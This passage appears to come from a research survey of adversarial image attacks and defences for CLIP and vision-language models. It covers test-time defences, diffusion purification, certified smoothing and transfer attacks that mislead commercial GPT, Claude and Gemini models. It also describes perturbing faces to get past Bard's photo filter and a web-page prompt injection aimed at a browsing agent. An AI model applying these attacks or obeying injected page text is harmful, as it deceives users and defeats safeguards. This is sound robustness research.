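The ATAC defence flips the image and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, then compares the five new embeddings with the original. For an attacked image, the differences tend to point in the same direction. If they agree closely enough, ATAC shifts the original embedding along their average direction.

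The next table compares the methods on a small CLIP model at 4/255. The first two columns of results are averages over 13 datasets, and the adaptive attacks cover six of them.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.6% | 0.1% | – | 3.6 |
| Test-time counterattack | 58.7% | 19.7% | 1.3% | 20.7 |
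| R-TPT | 60.4% | 33.1% | – | 916 |
| ATAC | 60.2% | 80.9% | 7.2% | 18.4 |

ATAC's 80.9% accuracy under attack is suspicious because it is higher than its clean accuracy. A competent attacker could always leave the image unchanged, so an attack should never raise accuracy. Su and Balogh traced the problem to the attack. An untargeted attack moves the embedding directly away from the correct class, so the movement reveals where that class lies, and ATAC reverses it. The label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in one-step training has a similar cause. When Su and Balogh raised the budget to 127.5/255, ATAC's accuracy on six datasets rose to 88.7%. With a targeted attack at 4/255, which reveals less about the correct class, accuracy was 35.4%.

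The adaptive attack that reduced ATAC's accuracy to 7.2% made the differences agree so that ATAC would apply its correction, while raising the loss of the whole defended system. On the same six datasets, CLIP encoders fine-tuned with TeCoA and PMG-AFT averaged 6.8% and 7.6% under ordinary PGD. These were weak versions, trained on a set of small images. ATAC therefore protects about as well as a poorly fine-tuned encoder, although it keeps far more clean accuracy.

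*R-TPT* (2025) adjusts CLIP's text input instead of the image. It makes many altered views of the image and tunes the prompt vectors until the model is confident about individual views. It then combines the views' predictions, giving more weight to those that seem reliable. With 64 views per image, this took about 250 times as long as plain CLIP. Su and Balogh didn't run an adaptive attack on it.

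Many published scores also come from tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the standard test for these defences, in which the attack targets plain CLIP and the defence is applied only afterwards. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) lists 60.0% for R-TPT on attacked ImageNet pictures and 60.7% for its own method, compared with 0.6% for plain CLIP. If its attacks followed the standard test, these figures apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

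Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) report in *ReACT-CLIP* that existing defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. Their method uses the change in class probabilities under slight shifts and similar alterations to determine whether to correct an image. Researchers continue to propose such defences, including *SmoothShift* (2026) for vision-language models.

Similar methods have a poor record with ordinary classifiers. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested several defences that run an optimisation on each image in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None was significantly more robust than a fixed network, and some weakened the underlying network.

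### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. To use one as a defence, a developer adds enough noise to an image to mask the perturbation, uses the model to produce a clean image from the result, and gives only that clean image to the classifier. The best-known version is DiffPure, from 2022.

Diffusion-based purification is difficult to test because the gradient must pass back through every denoising step, and the random noise changes each time. Storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with an approximate denoising process was more effective than AutoAttack.

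To attack DiffPure, *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results when needed, and averaged it over many random runs. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, more steps or more averaging no longer strengthened the attack. The paper concluded that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure had been too weak. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that re-evaluations found the original gains were overestimated, and that one measured robust accuracy at 45.83%. Purification therefore kept some robustness under stronger attacks, unlike test-time counterattack, but it runs a large image generator for every image.

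### A majority vote with a proof

Noise can also give a guarantee that no attack can break. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each colour value, on a scale where full brightness is 1.

Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning class. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

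R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve below it. For p = 0.5 it is 0, and for p = 0.99 it is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof looks for the network that would be easiest to fool among all those that give the winning class to a share p of the noisy copies. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the perturbation. Adding a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies towards this boundary, and the winning class keeps a share of

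Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. In the example, a perturbation of size 1 moves the cloud by two standard deviations. The winning class still gets Φ(0.33), or 63% of the copies. At 1.16 its share reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. Any other network with the same p does at least as well.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the attacker's methods, so masked gradients can't invalidate the guarantee. It holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the noise level and has unlimited computing power. But the network must recognise very noisy images, since noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes a pixel value by about half of full brightness. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images.

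### How little of a 4/255 budget the certificate covers

The certificate limits the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, while most of the attacks on CLIP and LLaVA limit the change to each value. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 6.09, more than five times the certified radius of 1.16. Spread evenly over the image, that radius allows a change of about 0.8/255 per value, less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The gap is larger for LLaVA-1.5, which uses 336 × 336 images, where changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 18.3.

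Stronger noise or a higher p would enlarge the radius, but neither could realistically raise it to 6.09. At p = 0.99, that radius would require σ = 2.6, making typical noise more than twice the full brightness range. At σ = 0.5, it would require the network to misclassify no more than about one in 10³³ noisy copies.

The guarantee is more useful against changes concentrated in a few values. A radius of 1 covers changing 100 values by 25 levels each, or ten values by 80 levels each, and both changes far exceed a budget of 4/255.

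Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures using a ResNet-50. For each radius, the table shows the share of pictures that the vote classified correctly with a certificate of at least that radius, using the noise level that worked best for it. The last column shows the radius spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Equivalent change to every value |
|---|---|---|
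| 0.5 | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 2.0/255 |

More noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes the images harder to recognise. Accuracy on unattacked images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

AdvXL's largest network kept 70.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of ℓ2 size 2, while the smoothed ResNet-50 had certificates for 19% of images at that size. AdvXL's network is much larger and newer, so the gap isn't entirely due to requiring a proof. These certified figures date from 2019 and are not the current record.

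*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how smoothing with other kinds of noise can certify regions other than ℓ2 balls, but it also notes a line of negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

### A hundred thousand copies per picture

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on a single graphics card, so certifying the standard 50,000 test pictures would take 64 days.

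The number of copies limits the radius even if the network never makes a mistake. If all 100 copies in a sample agree, p is above 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 3.8σ, which is about 2.5 times as large but takes a thousand times the computation.

Voting without computing a certificate is much quicker. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per picture and was 65% accurate at σ = 0.25. The procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can't change the winner but can make the vote so close that the system often gives no answer.

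### Smoothing for CLIP and vision-language models

A vision-language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list as a classifier does, so two noisy copies of a picture may lead to different wordings of the same answer. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second model, called an oracle, to sort the answers into classes so that the system can count votes. The certificate holds only if the oracle's error rate stays below a known limit. They also show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough, for example 100 to 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, with little loss in certified accuracy and radius. The model must still write a full answer for each copy.

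*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies the encoder's features instead of the final answer. It keeps the weights of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP frozen and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between clean and attacked features. By one of its measures, an image is protected if this minimum is above 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 may be too low for a useful caption, since Malik and colleagues measured an average of 0.53 in the ordinary LLaVA when the attack had ruined its captions. But they measured it after the connector, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

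### What each kind of figure tells a user

Robust accuracy measures performance on a whole test set under a particular attack, so users can't tell from it whether the answer for a new picture is safe.

A certificate applies to one picture, needs no correct label, and holds even if the picture has already been attacked. Suppose a user receives a picture, and the vote classifies it as "dog" with a certified radius of 1.16. Every picture within that distance gets the same answer, including the original if the attacker changed it by less than 1.16. The user therefore knows, with 99.9% confidence, that no perturbation that small caused the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because a certificate shows only that the vote is stable.

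Certificates of this size give no guarantee against changes of 4/255 across a whole photograph, so the user has to rely on measured robust accuracy and on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

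## Perturbed images tested on commercial models

Most of the attacks described so far used the target model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders must use transfer attacks, which are computed on open encoders such as CLIP. In 2023, one such attack made Google's chatbot Bard misdescribe about a fifth of the pictures in a test. In August 2026, a stronger one made GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash describe a subject of the attacker's choice more than half the time. Both tests used a budget of 16/255, at which people can often see the change.

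### Why a borrowed perturbation can work

The linear model from the first section gives a rough idea of how much of an attack carries over. Suppose an open model and a hidden model each have one weight for every one of an image's 150,528 values, and both sets of weights follow a bell curve around zero. The attacker sees only the open model's weights and changes every value by ε to match their signs. If the correlation between the two sets of weights is ρ, then on average

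shift in the hidden model's score = ρ · (shift from a white-box attack on it)

A white-box attack on such a model is about 310 times as effective as random noise. With a correlation of only 0.1, a perturbation made on another model is still 31 times as effective as noise, but it would have to be ten times as large to match the white-box attack. This may be why transfer studies allow pixel changes of up to 16/255, when white-box attacks on an ordinary LLaVA succeed at 2/255.

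Real models aren't linear, but those trained on similar photographs and captions learn similar features, including fragile ones. Perturbations transfer most easily between systems that share an encoder, as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo do. A commercial model's encoder may have a different design and training data, and the company's software may resize or compress the picture first. A perturbation that depends on quirks of the open encoder then has little effect.

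Computing the perturbation on several encoders at once reduces this dependence, because the features specific to each encoder partly cancel while the shared features remain. In the linear model, averaging three open models raises the correlation with the hidden model from 0.1 to about 0.16, if every pair of the four models is equally correlated.

### The 2023 test of Google's Bard

*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested Bard in September 2023 on 100 pictures perturbed at 16/255. One attack moved the pictures' embeddings in three open image encoders as far as possible from the originals. The other used three open vision-language models and tried to make them output a chosen sentence. An attack counted as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong. Mistakes about number, colour or background didn't count.

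The embedding attack succeeded on 22% of the pictures, and the sentence attack on 10%. The 10% is again the share of pictures in which Bard got the main object wrong, not the share of answers that contained the chosen sentence. Bard got the main object right in all the unperturbed pictures that it accepted. Dong and colleagues suggest that commercial image encoders resemble open ones more closely than commercial language models resemble open language models, so an attack that also depends on the language model transfers less well.

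Attacks seemed to succeed more often when they were computed on more encoders. In a smaller test on 20 pictures, attacks computed on a single encoder succeeded on at most one picture, those computed on two succeeded on two or three, and the attack computed on all three succeeded on four.

The researchers then gave the 100 pictures from the embedding attack to three other products.

| Product | Wrong main object | Refused the picture |
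|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% |

Bing Chat refused pictures because it detected noise in them, which is arguably the right response to an altered image. Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four, but its four-point lead over Bing Chat on 100 pictures could easily be due to chance.

Bard also refused pictures of people at the time, and the researchers tried to get faces past this filter. At 16/255 they succeeded with 4% of high-resolution portraits and 8% of low-resolution ones. At 32/255 the rates were 7% and 38%. The results suggest that low-resolution images are easier to attack, although the two sets of faces also differ in other ways.

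### Eleven commercial models in 2026

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 photographs, each 224 pixels wide, with 1,000 unrelated target photographs. They then used five open models to perturb each photograph at 16/255 so that its features resembled those of its target.

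The commercial model then described the perturbed picture and the target picture in up to 25 words each. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counted as a success if the rating was at least 0.5, which roughly means that the descriptions share a main subject. The table compares the new attack with M-Attack-v2, published earlier in 2026.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | New attack |
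|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

The GPT-5.6 models resisted both attacks better than GPT-5.5 did, and Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. These differences between model versions are small compared with those between attacks. On the six models in the main comparison, the new attack had an average success rate of 75.0%, while seven older ones ranged from 0.1% to 58.9%. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a resistant model. The 0.1% rate also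 shows that descriptions rarely match the target by accident.

Jia and colleagues also applied six filters to the perturbed pictures before giving them to the models. On 100 pairs, average success was 85.5% without a filter and 80.3% after JPEG compression. Reducing each colour to 16 levels makes the steps between levels slightly larger than the attack's budget, yet success was still 77.8%. The most effective filter, a learned image cleaner, lowered it to 58.7%. These 100 pairs were easier for the attack than the full set, and the researchers appear to have used them to choose the attack's settings. The drop from each filter is therefore more informative than the remaining success rate.

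An attacker may not need a new perturbation for every picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) used one perturbation per target and added it to many photographs. On photographs not used to compute the perturbation, the attack succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 56.7% against Gemini 2.0. An older method of making reusable perturbations reached 38.0% and 36.8%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are older than the models in the table.

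### A similar description is not the exact words

These success rates depend heavily on how similar the two descriptions have to be for an attack to count as a success. An earlier attack, M-Attack, succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 21.9% of cases at Jia and colleagues' similarity threshold of 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 2.1% for the same attack and model at a threshold of 0.8, and 0.2% at 0.9. Average similarity was 0.255 in both papers, so the threshold probably explains most of the difference.

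Stronger attacks also lose most of their success at strict thresholds. At a threshold of 0.8, the paper's attack succeeded in 17.7% of cases against GPT-5.4, 25.5% against Gemini 3.1 and 30.7% against Claude 4.7. It succeeded much more often against the older GPT-4o, in 54.3% of cases. At 0.9, FRA-Attack succeeded in 3.3% to 12.1% of cases against six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026).

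Even a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model wrote words the attacker chose. The white-box attacks that forced exact sentences used gradients computed through the language model, which an attacker can't do without the weights. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues measured how often a commercial model repeated a sentence chosen by the attacker. Their results show that an attacker without the weights can often change which object a commercial model describes. This is much weaker evidence of a threat than getting the model to output a chosen link or command would be.

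### More time to reason

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1 models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. In many of the text tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. For images, the researchers showed a version of o1 with vision the perturbed pictures from the Bard study, gave it a list of classes to choose from, and counted any wrong choice as a success for the attacker.

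More reasoning helped o1 only a little. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that the attack's success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. o1 also became more accurate on the unperturbed pictures, so part of the gain may be unrelated to resisting the attack. The perturbations were originally made to mislead Bard, and an attack designed for o1 might have done more damage.

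Extended reasoning made little difference to FRA-Attack's success against three newer models. At the 0.9 threshold, turning it on changed the success rate from 3.8% to 3.3% for GPT-5.4, from 12.1% to 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.0% to 4.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Average similarity to the target description changed by no more than 0.005 for any model. Longer reasoning probably has little effect because the language model still works from the encoder's output, which is already wrong.

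*Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested this explanation on open models with different encoders. Each model classified 200 images from the Bard attacks by choosing among 30 answers, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Perturbed, direct | Perturbed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
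| LLaVA with FARE-2 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Δ²LLaVA-8 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on perturbed pictures by 6.5 points with ordinary CLIP, 9.5 with FARE and 11.0 with Δ²LLaVA. Only the last two gains were statistically significant at the 1% level. But the gains with CLIP and FARE differ by only six pictures out of 200, so the table is weak evidence that a robust encoder makes reasoning more useful. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers applied FARE's training to the encoder of InternVL 3.5, an open model that can reason at length. Thousands of words of reasoning significantly improved the model's accuracy on perturbed pictures only after this training.

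A larger language model did not solve the problem either. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers, the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-VL fell from 57.0% on clean images to 13.0% on perturbed ones. Reasoning raised its accuracy on perturbed images only to 18.0%.

The same study tested adding text to the prompt as a substitute for reasoning. For a picture of a football, the prompt told the model to trust the text over the image and repeated up to five times that the ball was round. A white-box attacker with the very large budget of 64/255 then needed 63 PGD steps on average to mislead Δ²LLaVA, compared with 25 without the text. For ordinary LLaVA, the number rose only from about 6 to 7. Because the added text contained the correct answer, the test measures how well the model follows text that contradicts a picture. A real user wouldn't know the answer in advance.

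### Robust encoders against borrowed perturbations

Δ²LLaVA was as accurate on the perturbed Bard pictures as on the clean ones, although the perturbation budget of 16/255 was twice the one used in its training. Malik and colleagues ran two tests of how far such protection extends.

The first test used the Bard study's attack method to compute perturbations at 16/255 on five open encoders. GPT-4 judged whether LLaVA's descriptions of 100 pictures named the main object. LLaVA was 10% to 12% more accurate with either AdvXLCLIP encoder than with the closest robust alternatives.

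The second is the transfer test from the section on LLaVA. Perturbations of 8/255 computed on ordinary CLIP barely affected the robust encoders, but those computed on a robust encoder did more damage. Perturbations from AdvXL's ViT-H lowered LLaVA's COCO caption score from 110.4 to 95.1 when its image encoder was AdvXL's ViT-g, from 117.9 to 96.6 with FARE-4, and from 126.5 to 111.8 with CLIP.

Malik and colleagues report that perturbations transfer strongly within the AdvXL family but little between families. The caption scores don't show this clearly, since FARE-4's score fell more than ViT-g's. The scores do show that testing with perturbations made on ordinary CLIP can make a robust encoder look safer than it is. Perturbations made on other encoders still did far less damage than white-box ones, which lowered ViT-g's score to 46.6.

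### Models that act on what they see

A wrong description can do more harm when a model acts on it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that vision-language models driving a vehicle crash more often and complete fewer routes under attack. Dong and colleagues and Jia and colleagues measured only descriptions in their tests of commercial models. An agent that misdescribes a picture might still take the right action, for instance if the text on a web page contradicts its description.

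In one test in OpenAI's 2025 study, Zaremba and colleagues inserted written instructions into a web page to make a web-browsing agent output "COMPROMISED" instead of answering the user's question. With enough reasoning by the model, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The model can recognise a sentence on a web page as an instruction that didn't come from the user, and ignore it. A perturbed picture contains no such instruction to reject, so this result is little evidence of how the agent would handle one.
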